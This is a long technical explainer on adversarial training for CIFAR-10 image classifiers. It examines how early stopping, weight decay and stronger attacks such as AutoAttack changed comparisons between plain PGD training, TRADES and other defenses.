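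Ordinary PGD takes all its steps even if the network already misclassifies the image after the second one. The remaining steps push the image further into another class's region, where real images of that class also lie. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that fitting such examples lowers clean accuracy. Their attack stops a set number of steps after the first misclassification, usually zero to three. Images that the network keeps classifying correctly still receive the full attack. Stopping early saves backward passes, particularly early in training, when a few steps are often enough to cause a misclassification.

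On CIFAR-10, they reported 89.3% clean accuracy for a wide residual network, compared with 87.3% for plain PGD training. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was almost the same (46.1% compared with 45.8%). The plain PGD figures came from an earlier paper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shortened attack.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) ran a more controlled test in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without the shortened attack, and for each network they reported the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD. For the shortened attack, they increased the number of extra steps taken after the network misclassified an example by one at two points during training, and they tried three pairs of points.

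| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD | 82.5% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| Shortened, extra step at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.5% | 52.7% | 46.6% |
| Shortened, extra step at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.6% | 53.2% | 46.0% |
| Shortened, extra step at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.7% | 52.9% | 46.0% |

Measured with PGD, the shortened attack seems to raise clean accuracy by three or four points while lowering robust accuracy by less than one point. Measured with AutoAttack, the loss in robust accuracy is two to two and a half points. That tradeoff may still be worthwhile for some uses, but going back to an earlier checkpoint raised the wide network's robust accuracy by eight points and lowered its clean accuracy by only half a point.

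A training run can stop training early, stop the attack early, do both or do neither. Of the 21 training set-ups that Pang and colleagues tabulated, two stopped training early and two others stopped the attack early. If a paper mentions "early stopping" without specifying which kind, readers cannot tell whether its networks avoided robust overfitting.

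## How did plain training match TRADES?

Most of TRADES's published lead over plain PGD training came from stopping training earlier. Its released code stops one epoch after the first learning-rate cut, close to when robust accuracy peaks, while the plain PGD network in the comparison was trained on a 200-epoch schedule. When Rice and colleagues compared the best checkpoint from each method, plain PGD training did as well as TRADES or slightly better.

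### The loss and the trade-off behind it

Zhang and colleagues start from the observation that a network can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may misclassify the clean image already, or it may classify the clean image correctly but so close to a decision boundary that an allowed perturbation carries the image across. They call the share of images in the second group the boundary error:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

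Since each error is 100% minus the matching accuracy, the boundary error is just clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

The two parts can conflict, as a toy example in the paper shows. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, divided into intervals of length ε whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that learns this pattern perfectly has 100% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, because an attacker who can move any input by ε can always reach an interval with the opposite label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, because attacks can't change its answer. Which classifier is better depends on how much you care about attacks.

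TRADES makes that preference a setting. In its loss, *f*(*x*) stands for the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attack can move the prediction from the clean-image prediction, and β sets its weight (the paper writes 1/λ). The correct label *y* does not appear in the second term, so a confident wrong answer adds almost nothing to that term as long as it stays the same under attack. Plain PGD training has only one term and no setting like β.

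The TRADES training attack maximises the second term. It has to start from the clean image plus a little random noise, because at the clean image the two predictions are identical and so the gradient is zero.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at a radius of 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
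| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β in TRADES increases robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, but the robustness gains shrink as β grows. Going from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.4 points. The main TRADES result came from a wide network with β set to 6.

The TRADES loss is based on two theorems for problems with two classes. They show that a loss of this form is an upper bound on the robust error and that, under certain conditions, there is no tighter bound of the same generality. Zhang and colleagues describe the extension to ten classes as a heuristic. They analyse the average over the whole distribution of images and leave finite training sets to future work. Robust overfitting is a gap in robust error between the training set and the rest of the distribution, so the theorems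 give no reason to expect TRADES to avoid it.

### What the 2019 paper claimed, and against which baseline

TRADES reportedly raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 57%, from at most about 47% for earlier defenses in the same setting. The 47% figure is for plain PGD training and probably comes from the 2017 leaderboard.

The paper contains another hint that this figure was borrowed. Zhang and colleagues trained their own plain PGD network for a separate test, in which the attacker computes perturbations on one network and tries them on another. It had 85.49% clean accuracy, whereas the plain network in the main comparison had 87.30%, so these were different networks. They report only transferred attacks against the plain network they trained, although a direct PGD attack on it would have given a plain baseline from the same laboratory.

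### One epoch after the cut

The TRADES paper gives 100 epochs of training, and its pseudocode runs "until training converged". But Rice and colleagues noticed that the released code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76. When they ran TRADES for the full 100 epochs, the checkpoint right after the first learning rate cut had the highest robust accuracy on the test images. Pang and colleagues also describe TRADES as using early stopping, through the cut at epoch 75.

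One epoch at the lower learning rate gives most of the benefit, as seen in the ResNet-18 log of plain training. According to the notes in *robust overfitting*, stopping one epoch after the cut is often best.

An unfair comparison can arise without anyone intending it. Mądry and colleagues trained to the end of a long schedule, which is sensible in ordinary training, and published the resulting network. A second group develops a new loss, finds that accuracy is good right after the learning rate falls, and stops there, which also saves more than half of the epochs. It then compares its score with the published one. The dataset, type of network, radius and attack all match, and these are what a careful reviewer would check.

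Longer training made the 200-epoch baseline eight points worse, but before 2020 there was little reason to suspect this. The number of epochs looks like a detail about computing budgets, and anyone who noticed it would probably have assumed that the extra training helped the baseline.

It is unclear why TRADES trained for 76 epochs. Rice and colleagues write that it used the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on the test set. That may be true, but a fixed schedule of 76 epochs would give the same network without anyone comparing checkpoints at the end, and the released code doesn't show how the schedule was chosen.

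### The reruns

Rice and colleagues trained one wide residual network with plain PGD and another with the TRADES code. According to the notes in *robust overfitting*, they changed only the learning-rate schedule in that code, replacing it with the 200-epoch one from 2017. They then attacked the best checkpoints with the 20-step PGD attack from the TRADES paper and with their own implementation of PGD, which they found slightly more effective.

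| Network on CIFAR-10 | TRADES authors' 20-step PGD | Rice and colleagues' PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training, best checkpoint | 57.7% | 56.8% |
| TRADES, as published in 2019 | 56.6% | – |
| TRADES, rerun, best checkpoint | 55.9% | 55.0% |

The second attack is probably the ten-step one from their main run, since the plain network scores 56.8% in both places. The first attack's twenty steps of 0.003 add up to 0.060, slightly less than the 0.062 width of the allowed range, so they cannot quite move a pixel value from one end to the other. Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 0.078, which is enough. Both networks score 0.9 points lower under the second attack, and the plain network stays 1.8 points ahead.

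I would not treat that lead as strong evidence that one loss is better than the other, because there is only one run of each. The TRADES rerun scored 0.7 points below the published TRADES network, although the longer schedule gave Rice and colleagues a slightly better TRADES checkpoint than the short one.

A difference of about a point can come from chance. Both rerun checkpoints were also chosen using the test images, which probably raises each score by a fraction of a point. The reruns support the claim that plain training matched TRADES, but only weakly support the claim that it did better.

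TRADES also overfits. Its robust accuracy had fallen to 49.4% by the end of the 200 epochs. Rice and colleagues compare this with a best of 55.9% in their main text and 55.0% in their appendix, so the fall was either 6.5 or 5.6 points, depending on which attack produced the final figure. They trained two networks with TRADES, each on two schedules, and robust accuracy declined in three of the four runs. The exception was a ResNet-18 on the 100-epoch schedule, and they suggest that the smaller network and the short schedule together limited the overfitting.

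### Where the gap of nine and a half points went

The published gap was 56.61 minus 47.04, or 9.57 points. Early stopping was worth 8.2 points in the plain run, equal to 86% of it. That percentage is only a comparison of sizes, since the two numbers come from different networks and slightly different attacks. Going from the old baseline to the new one step by step shows what else changed:

| Network and attack | Robust accuracy | Change in points |
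|---|---|---|
| Released 2017 network, 20-step PGD | 47.0% | |
| New plain run, end of training, ten-step PGD | 48.6% | +1.6 |
| Same run, best checkpoint, same attack | 56.8% | +8.2 |
| Same checkpoint, TRADES authors' 20-step PGD | 57.7% | +0.9 |

Only the 8.2 points isolate the effect of early stopping, because nothing but the checkpoint changes. The 1.6 points combine the effects of several differences, including ten attack steps in training instead of seven. The last 0.9 points come from the weaker attack, not from training.

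Comparing the methods at the same stage of training gives a similar result. At their best checkpoints, plain training leads by 1.8 points (56.8% against 55.0%). At the end of training, TRADES leads by 0.8 points (49.4% against 48.6%), if the same attack produced both figures. The 2019 comparison was between TRADES near its best and plain training at its end, and the reruns give TRADES a 6.4-point lead when compared that way. Comparing plain training at its best with TRADES at its end would give plain training a 7.4-point lead.

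Plain training matched TRADES because early stopping reduced boundary error, which the TRADES loss was designed to reduce, by about as much. Under the same 20-step attack, boundary error was 40.3 points for the released 2017 network, 28.3 for the published TRADES network, and 28.4 for the best plain checkpoint. The plain network's small lead in robust accuracy over the published TRADES result comes from its higher clean accuracy, 86.1% against 84.9%.

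TRADES still has a parameter, β, that lets a user trade robustness for clean accuracy or the reverse, while early stopping offers no comparable control. The reruns used one setting aimed at high robustness, so they test the record score but not how the methods compare at other points on the trade-off. Each method also ran from its own code, so other training settings were not matched.

In another rerun, against an ℓ2 attacker with radius 128/255, the best TRADES checkpoint had 46.4% robust accuracy, compared with 71.6% for plain training. This 25-point gap more likely reflects a poor configuration than a weakness of the TRADES loss. Rice and colleagues could find no ℓ2 training settings for CIFAR-10 in the TRADES paper or code, so they used attack settings that had worked for plain training.

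### Were the networks the same size?

Rice and colleagues write that they used the same architecture as TRADES, "a Wide ResNet with depth 28 and width factor 10", and the sentence also appears in the published conference version. But Zhang and colleagues, who introduced TRADES, used depth 34, according to both their paper and their code.

The text's figure of 28 layers is probably wrong and the comparison is probably sound, because the training scripts in *robust overfitting* build wide networks of depth 34, as the TRADES code does. If the plain network did have 28 layers, the result would be stronger, because plain training would have matched TRADES with a smaller network.

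### The TRADES authors' response

Zhang and colleagues' repository contains no reply to the 2020 paper. Its front page mentions neither that paper nor early stopping, and still presents TRADES as "a new baseline method for adversarial defenses". Its table of attacks on the released CIFAR-10 network has an entry from August 2021, a year and a half after the reruns appeared, so the page was still being maintained.

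## Which other claimed gains shrank, and why?

Most robustness gains claimed over plain PGD training before 2020 shrank, but early stopping accounts for only some of the reductions. Rice and colleagues wrote that early stopping could match "virtually all" recent gains, but they cited four methods and had rerun only TRADES. Stronger attacks removed many of the other gains, leaving little for a better baseline to match, though gains from additional training images survived.

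### What "virtually all" rests on

The four cited methods are logit pairing, feature denoising, ME-Net and TRADES. Rice and colleagues dropped the qualifier "virtually" in the notes to their code, where they wrote that early stopping could match "all of the algorithmic gains" over PGD training.

They treated TRADES as the leading method, and a baseline that matches TRADES should also match the methods TRADES had beaten. That inference is reasonable if all the methods were tested on the same dataset, at the same perturbation radius, with an attack that works on every network. Those conditions mostly don't hold for the other three methods.

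In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow penalized differences between a network's raw scores for a clean image and for its attacked version, much as TRADES later did with predictions. They reported that ImageNet accuracy under PGD rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two variants that take less compute because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing compares the scores of different clean images, and logit squeezing penalizes large scores.

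For logit pairing, Rice and colleagues cite a critique instead of the original paper. In that critique, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks with all three variants and attacked them at a radius of 16/255, twice the usual one. The default attack took ten steps from one starting point, while the strongest took 400 larger steps from each of 100 starting points. "Half" means that half of the training images were attacked.

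| Training method | Clean accuracy | Default PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Half adversarial training | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Half, with adversarial logit pairing | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Full adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Full, with adversarial logit pairing | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

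Logit squeezing looks like the best method in the table under the default attack but is almost worthless under the strongest one. Adversarial logit pairing keeps a gain of about three points when half of the images are attacked ones, and none when all of them are. The 0.3-point deficit in the last row is too small to be meaningful with only 1,000 test images. So most of the claimed gain had disappeared more than a year before Rice and colleagues published, for a reason unrelated to when training stopped.

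In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed deleting random pixels from an image before it reaches the network, then filling them in by matrix estimation, which assumes the image has a simple overall structure. They hoped the deletion would break up the perturbation and the reconstruction would restore the object. A ResNet-18 using this method with adversarial training reportedly kept 52.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

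Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with plain PGD that reached 53.3% at its best checkpoint, so the two methods appear equal. But they don't make this comparison themselves, and the two figures were measured with different attacks.

They give neither a rerun nor a published accuracy for feature denoising. Croce and Hein's independent evaluation doesn't include it either, so neither paper offers direct evidence that early stopping matches it.

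### The defenses under one attack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. The table below gives twelve of their CIFAR-10 results, including some methods that Rice and colleagues did not cite among the matched gains:

- Carmon and colleagues (2019) and Alayrac and colleagues (2019) added unlabeled images to the training data.
- Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) pretrained their network on other images.
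- Qin and colleagues (2019) trained the loss to be nearly linear around each image, which they call local linearization.
- Zhang and Wang (2019) introduced feature scattering, and Kim and Wang (2020) "sensible" adversarial learning. Both changed how training generates or uses attacked images.

"Wide 34-10" means a wide residual network with 34 layers and width factor 10. The fourth column gives accuracy under the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD alone.

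| Defense | Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled images, Carmon and colleagues | Wide 28-10 | 62.5% | 61.7% | 59.5% |
| Unlabeled images, Alayrac and colleagues | Wide 106-8 | 56.3% | 60.2% | 56.0% |
| Pretraining, Hendrycks and colleagues | Wide 28-10 | 57.4% | 57.2% | 54.9% |
| Plain PGD, early-stopped, Rice and colleagues | Wide 34-20 | 58% | 57.0% | 53.4% |
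| TRADES (radius 0.031) | Wide 34-10 | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% |
| Local linearization, Qin and colleagues | Wide 40-8 | 52.8% | 55.7% | 52.8% |
| Plain PGD, Engstrom and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 53.3% | 51.7% | 49.3% |
| Plain PGD, released 2017 network | Wide 34-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.0% |
| One-step training, Wong and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 46.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% |
| Feature scattering, Zhang and Wang | Wide 28-10 | 60.6% | 64.4% | 36.6% |
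| Sensible adversarial learning, Kim and Wang | Wide 34-10 | 57.2% | 56.6% | 34.2% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 52.8% | 30.1% | 26.3% |

Qin and colleagues and ME-Net both reported 52.8% accuracy. The figure from Qin and colleagues was sound, but ME-Net's was double its AutoAttack result. Qin and colleagues had tested their network with 200 steps of PGD from 180 starting points, which takes more computation than AutoAttack.

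Croce and Hein tested 28 CIFAR-10 networks with no random component at a radius of 8/255 or 0.031. Eighteen scored less than six points below their reported accuracy, and the other ten scored more than eleven points below it. This gap usually makes it easy to tell a slightly optimistic figure from one that depended on a weak attack.

### Gains that a stronger baseline matched

Under AutoAttack, TRADES and local linearization still beat the released 2017 network by about nine points. But their lead over plain PGD adversarial training shrank, because the early-stopped network scores 53.4% without a new loss.

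Two smaller gains probably belong here too. Kumari and colleagues (2019) and Mao and colleagues (2019) used new methods to train networks of the same size as the 2017 one, and these reached 49.1% and 47.4% under AutoAttack. Those scores are about five and three points above the 2017 network's 44.0%, but the ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues trained with plain PGD reached 49.3%, so a better plain run would have been enough to match them. The 44.0% that everyone compared against was a weak baseline even without the early-stopping result.

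Of the new robustness methods that use neither extra data nor randomness, only those four beat the 2017 network at this radius. The early-stopped network beats all four, so the claim by Rice and colleagues holds on this list, though partly because so few real gains were left to match.

### The early-stopped network was twice as wide

The comparison with TRADES in this ranking is uneven because the network from Rice and colleagues is twice as wide. They released two wide networks, with width factors of 10 and 20, whose best robust accuracies under ten-step PGD were 56.8% and 58.2%. The reported 58% fits the wider one. Croce and Hein record the ranked network's architecture as Wide 34-20, and *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the same architecture with the same 85.34% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy. The TRADES network has a width factor of 10. Doubling the width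 roughly quadruples the number of weights, because each layer connects twice as many inputs to twice as many outputs.

The extra width added 1.4 points under ten-step PGD. If it added about the same under AutoAttack, the narrower plain network would score around 52.0%, a point below TRADES.

The TRADES figure also needs a small correction, because Croce and Hein tested that network at a radius of 0.031 instead of 8/255, which is about 0.0314. Its accuracy falls from 84.9% with no attack to 53.1% at 0.031, or about one point for every 0.001 of radius, so it would probably score about 52.7% at 8/255.

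With both corrections, TRADES leads by roughly 0.7 points. This estimated lead is smaller than many differences between training runs, but it reverses the order from the reruns, where the early-stopped network led by 1.8 points under PGD at equal width. One reason is that PGD overestimates the early-stopped network's robustness more than that of TRADES. Switching from cross-entropy to AutoAttack's other loss lowers robust accuracy by 3.6 points for the early-stopped network and 2.2 points for TRADES.

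None of this restores the nine-point gain, because at 52.0% a plain network of the same size would still be eight points above the 2017 one. The evidence supports saying that the early-stopped network matched TRADES to within about a point, but not that it was better. The repository's notes rank it first among defenses without additional data, which was true of the network but is little evidence about the method.

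### Gains that a stronger attack removed

The published figures for Kim and Wang's network (57.2%) and TRADES (56.4%) are similar. Plain training reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, so someone comparing these figures would conclude that early stopping had matched both methods. Under AutoAttack, TRADES keeps 53.1%, but Kim and Wang's network keeps 34.2%, which is about ten points less than the 2017 baseline.

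The choice of loss in the attack explains most of that drop. Auto-PGD left Kim and Wang's network with 56.6% accuracy when it used cross-entropy, close to the reported figure, but only 35.9% when it used the ratio loss. Feature scattering similarly fell from 64.4% with cross-entropy to 37.3% with the ratio loss.

Another clue is that PGD grew stronger on Kim and Wang's network when its steps were twice as long as the radius. Accuracy was 51.3% with these steps and 59.2% with steps of a tenth of the radius. On most networks, such long steps weaken PGD because each one overshoots. Croce and Hein liken PGD with such long steps to an informed random search, which would do relatively well if training had made the loss surface hard to climb. Mosbach and colleagues had found such surfaces, full of local maxima, in networks trained with logit pairing.

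These methods also seemed to avoid the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Kim and Wang's network has 91.5% clean accuracy and the feature-scattering network has 90.0%, compared with 85.3% for the early-stopped network. Improving both together may be a real advance, but in these cases the apparent improvement was a reason to test the networks with another attack.

ME-Net's accuracy fell for a different reason, which was its randomness. The network deletes different pixels each time it processes an image, so the gradient also changes and a single gradient is unreliable for an attack. Croce and Hein therefore averaged 20 gradients at every step. The cross-entropy attack alone reduced accuracy to 30.1%, so the choice of loss was not the obstacle. They could test this network on only 1,000 images, but sampling error is far too small to explain a 26-point fall. Croce and colleagues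 later excluded randomized networks from RobustBench because such defenses often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness.

**Early stopping could not have matched every claimed gain as published.** Zhang and Wang reported 60.6% for feature scattering, and Wang and Zhang (2019) reported 66.9% for another method. Both papers appeared before the early-stopping result, and Rice and colleagues cite neither. Even Rice and colleagues' double-width network, at 58.2% under PGD, falls short of both figures. AutoAttack later reduced those figures to 36.6% and 26.9%, so the claim about "virtually all" gains was closer to the truth than the evidence published at the time suggested.

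### Gains that survived

The three networks above early-stopped PGD in the table all used training images from outside CIFAR-10. The best, from Carmon and colleagues, has 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its six-point lead is more impressive because the network is about half as wide as the early-stopped one and has fewer layers. The smaller leads of the networks from Alayrac and colleagues (2.6 points) and Hendrycks and colleagues (1.5 points) are harder to interpret, because each network differs from the early-stopped one in several ways.

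Rice and colleagues ran a more direct test of the same idea. They trained a ResNet-18 on batches that were half CIFAR-10 images and half images from a set of 500,000 originally unlabeled photographs, which an ordinary classifier had labeled. At its best checkpoint, the network had 59.8% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 53.3% for the same architecture without the extra images. Each epoch took about twice as much computation.

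Early stopping still mattered in that run. After training had settled, robust accuracy varied by almost ten points between checkpoints, and it averaged 52.9% at the end. Someone who used the last checkpoint could have concluded that half a million extra images hadn't helped.

Rice and colleagues found that additional data was the only remedy for overfitting that improved much on early stopping. Their claim that early stopping matches other gains therefore covers only "algorithmic" ones, which come from better ways to learn from the same images.

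### Methods designed for speed

Three methods near the 2017 network in the ranking were meant to roughly match the robustness of plain PGD training with much less computation, so their scores don't make them failed improvements. They either take fewer attack steps or reduce the computation needed for each gradient. Under AutoAttack, Wong and colleagues' one-step training keeps 43.2% accuracy, a method by Shafahi and colleagues (2019) keeps 41.5%, and one by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) keeps 44.8%. Rice and colleagues cite these methods separately, as work on efficiency.

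Early stopping doesn't erase the computational savings of one-step training. Stopping a long run early saves about half of the computation. One-step training saves about four fifths in every epoch, because it needs two gradient computations per image instead of eleven, and it can also use a short schedule.

Early stopping does change how much robustness one-step training gives up for its speed. One-step training seems to lose less than a point compared with the released 2017 network. But a one-step network scores about five points below the early-stopped ResNet-18 of the same size from Pang and colleagues, which kept 48.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

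### Other datasets and attackers

On CIFAR-100, Rice and colleagues reported 28.1% robust accuracy for the early-stopped plain network, but AutoAttack lowered it to 19.0%. The pretrained network of Hendrycks and colleagues kept 28.4% under AutoAttack. Ordinary PGD with the same cross-entropy loss, given 100 steps and five starting points, had already brought the plain network down to 20.6%, yet the same kind of attack took only about a point off the CIFAR-10 network. It is therefore unclear whether ten-step PGD had greatly exaggerated the plain network's robustness on CIFAR-100.

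A more likely explanation is that Croce and Hein received the wrong checkpoint. In the CIFAR-100 run, the best checkpoint had 28.1% robust and 52.7% clean accuracy, while the last five epochs averaged 21.4% robust and 54.1% clean. The network that Croce and Hein tested had 20.6% robust accuracy under PGD and 53.8% clean accuracy, both much closer to the averages from the last five epochs. The repository describes the released weights as the best ones, so this remains a guess. If it is right, the 19.0% was measured on a network after robust overfitting and is not evidence about early stopping on CIFAR-100.

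Against an ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network kept 67.7% accuracy, less than the 69.2% of the plain PGD network from Engstrom and colleagues. This time the early-stopped network was the smaller one, a ResNet-18 compared with Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50. Augustin and colleagues (2020), who also trained on images from outside CIFAR-10, had the highest accuracy, 72.9%.

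The list has gaps because several authors did not reply to Croce and Hein's requests or could not supply a network. Croce and Hein used released weights, networks supplied on request and, in a few cases, networks they retrained from published code. Most methods are represented by a single network, whose authors chose its architecture, schedule and checkpoint. The evaluation is therefore good at exposing figures that depended on a weak attack, where the errors reach 20 or 30 points, but much less good at ranking the three methods between 52.8% and 53.4%.

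## Was it early stopping or the rest of the training recipe?

Plain PGD training caught up with TRADES in 2020 both because it stopped early and because it used a stronger weight decay than the TRADES code. When the two methods use the same weight decay, TRADES leads again on CIFAR-10, but by one to two points on wide networks instead of nine and a half.

Pang and colleagues began by asking why plain PGD adversarial training finished slightly ahead of TRADES in the 2020 reruns, even though TRADES had also stopped early. If both methods stop near their peak, any benefit from the TRADES loss should put TRADES ahead. Either the loss gave no benefit or the plain run had some other advantage.

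They found three differences between the two codebases apart from the loss and the schedule. TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. TRADES started the training attack close to the clean image, while plain training started it anywhere within the radius. The two also handled batch normalization differently during the attack. Rice and colleagues had changed only the learning-rate schedule when they reran the TRADES code, so all three differences remained.

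### The settings in 21 papers

Pang and colleagues then tabulated the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 adversarial training methods, taking them from the papers or from the released code. The settings varied widely:

| Setting | Values in the 21 methods |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0001 in four, 0.0002 in nine, 0.0005 in eight |
| Epochs | 30 to 300 |
| Batch size | 32 to 256, with 128 in eleven |
| Highest learning rate | 0.01 to 0.3 |

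Only two of the other twenty methods used the same weight decay, batch size, learning rate and schedule as the 2017 baseline. Most of the papers still compared their robust accuracy with the baseline's, usually on the same kind of network and at the same perturbation radius. The mismatches matter if any of these settings changes robust accuracy much, which few people had measured at the time.

### Weight decay

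Weight decay adds a term to each update of the network's weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta L + \lambda\,\theta\big)$$

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The term λθ pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size, and the pull is five times as strong with a λ of 0.0005 as with 0.0001. In ordinary training, the choice among values this small makes little difference to the final accuracy.

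Weight decay made a large difference in adversarial training. Pang and colleagues trained a wide residual network with 34 layers and width factor 10 using plain PGD, and changed only the weight decay. Each row shows the checkpoint with the best test accuracy under ten-step PGD, so all three runs benefited from early stopping.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
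| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

Raising weight decay from the lowest value to the highest added 5.8 points under AutoAttack. The "more than 7%" in the paper's abstract is the gain under PGD. Clean accuracy changed by less than half a point, so a researcher who tuned weight decay on clean images would have had no reason to prefer any value. A network twice as wide gained 5.7 points.

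Dropping the learning rate earlier does not make up for a low weight decay. A lower weight decay lets the network learn faster at first, but robust overfitting also begins sooner, so the low-decay runs might have been less robust only because they had started to overfit before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. Pang and colleagues tested this by cutting the rate at epochs 40 and 45 instead, just before overfitting set in. The low-decay networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one trained with a weight decay of 0.0005, but they were still less robust.

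Rice and colleagues had tried several weight decays too, but the smallest was 0.0005, the value they already used. Thirteen of the 21 surveyed methods used a lower value, so the Rice search could not have shown that the baseline had an advantage over those methods.

Weight decay seems to matter much more in some training recipes than in others, so the size of its effect is less certain than the table suggests. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on a network with 28 layers and the same width. Removing weight decay lowered robust accuracy by about five points, but values of 0.0001 and 0.0005 gave almost the same accuracy, 50.7% and 50.8%. Their schedule, code and way of choosing checkpoints all differed from those of Pang and colleagues, and it is unclear which of these explains the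 disagreement.

### Early stopping and weight decay together

Results from three groups allow a rough estimate of how early stopping and weight decay combine. The network released in 2017 used a weight decay of 0.0002 and probably comes from the end of its run. Rice and colleagues provide the best and final checkpoints at 0.0005, and Pang and colleagues provide the best checkpoint at 0.0002.

| Weight decay | End of training | Best checkpoint on test images |
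|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 47.0% | 52.1% |
| 0.0005 | 48.6% | 56.8% |

These are accuracies under PGD, with 20 steps for the 2017 network and ten for the others. By this estimate, early stopping added about five points at the old weight decay and eight at the new, higher one. Raising the weight decay added less than two points at the end of training and almost five at the best checkpoint.

The 8.2 points that Rice and colleagues gained from early stopping depended partly on a higher weight decay, which they had not singled out. Early stopping at the old weight decay would probably have left plain PGD training well short of TRADES. Raising the weight decay without stopping early would have helped even less.

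The estimate is rough because the four networks differ in other ways. The 2017 network, for example, was trained against seven attack steps instead of ten. The effect of that difference is probably small, since Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.75 points by going from eight steps to ten.

### Batch normalization, label smoothing and other settings

Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance. In training mode, it computes these from the current batch and also updates a running average, which it uses in evaluation mode. An adversarial training loop can run the attack in either mode. TRADES used evaluation mode. Rice and colleagues used training mode, which adds the statistics of every intermediate perturbation to the running average used at test time.

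Pang and colleagues compared the modes on six architectures. Evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points. The choice of mode therefore explains almost none of the disagreement about robustness, but it can distort comparisons of clean accuracy.

Label smoothing trains the network towards a probability below 100% for the correct class, for example slightly above 90%. On the wide network, the best amount of smoothing raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.2% to 53.0%. Gowal and colleagues found no clear pattern when they varied the amount, with results between 50.3% and 51.3%. Since smoothing can cause gradient masking, Pang and colleagues checked the ResNet-18 gains with 1,000-step PGD and found they were still only about half a point.

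Other settings made larger differences. When Pang and colleagues raised the batch size from 128 to 512 without changing the learning rate, the wide network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 6.4 points. Raising the learning rate in proportion recovered most of that accuracy. Switching from the usual stochastic gradient descent with momentum to Adam lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.7 points. Warming up the learning rate or the perturbation radius over the first epochs hardly mattered.

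The training schedule affects robust accuracy even when every run uses a checkpoint chosen on validation images, because early stopping can only pick from the checkpoints a run produces. Gowal and colleagues got 47.3% from a 50-epoch run, 49.9% from 100 epochs and 50.8% from 200. A cosine schedule gave 47.5%, more than three points below the stepwise one.

### TRADES with the same settings

Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES on the 34-layer wide network with each combination of weight decay and batch-normalization mode. The figures below are for a radius of 8/255.

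| Weight decay and mode during the attack | Plain, clean | TRADES, clean | Plain, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002, training mode | 86.1% | 84.5% | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0002, evaluation mode | – | 85.2% | – | 51.5% |
| 0.0005, training mode | 86.1% | 84.0% | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| 0.0005, evaluation mode | 87.4% | 85.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% |

The 2020 reruns compared plain training at 0.0005 in training mode with TRADES at 0.0002 in evaluation mode. For the same comparison in this table, plain training leads by 0.7 points (52.2% against 51.5%). Under ten-step PGD it leads by 2.0 points, close to the 1.8 points that Rice and colleagues found. Another group therefore reproduced their result after retraining both networks.

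But TRADES is ahead in every row with figures for both methods, by 2.2 points at the lower weight decay and by 1.6 or 1.9 points at the higher one. If TRADES gets the higher weight decay and plain adversarial training the lower one, the gap grows to about five points. So the comparison can show anything from a 0.7-point lead for plain adversarial training to a five-point lead for TRADES, depending on the weight decay, which many papers mention only in an appendix.

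This reversal resolves the puzzle. The TRADES loss does improve robustness, but in 2020 a less favourable weight decay hid the improvement.

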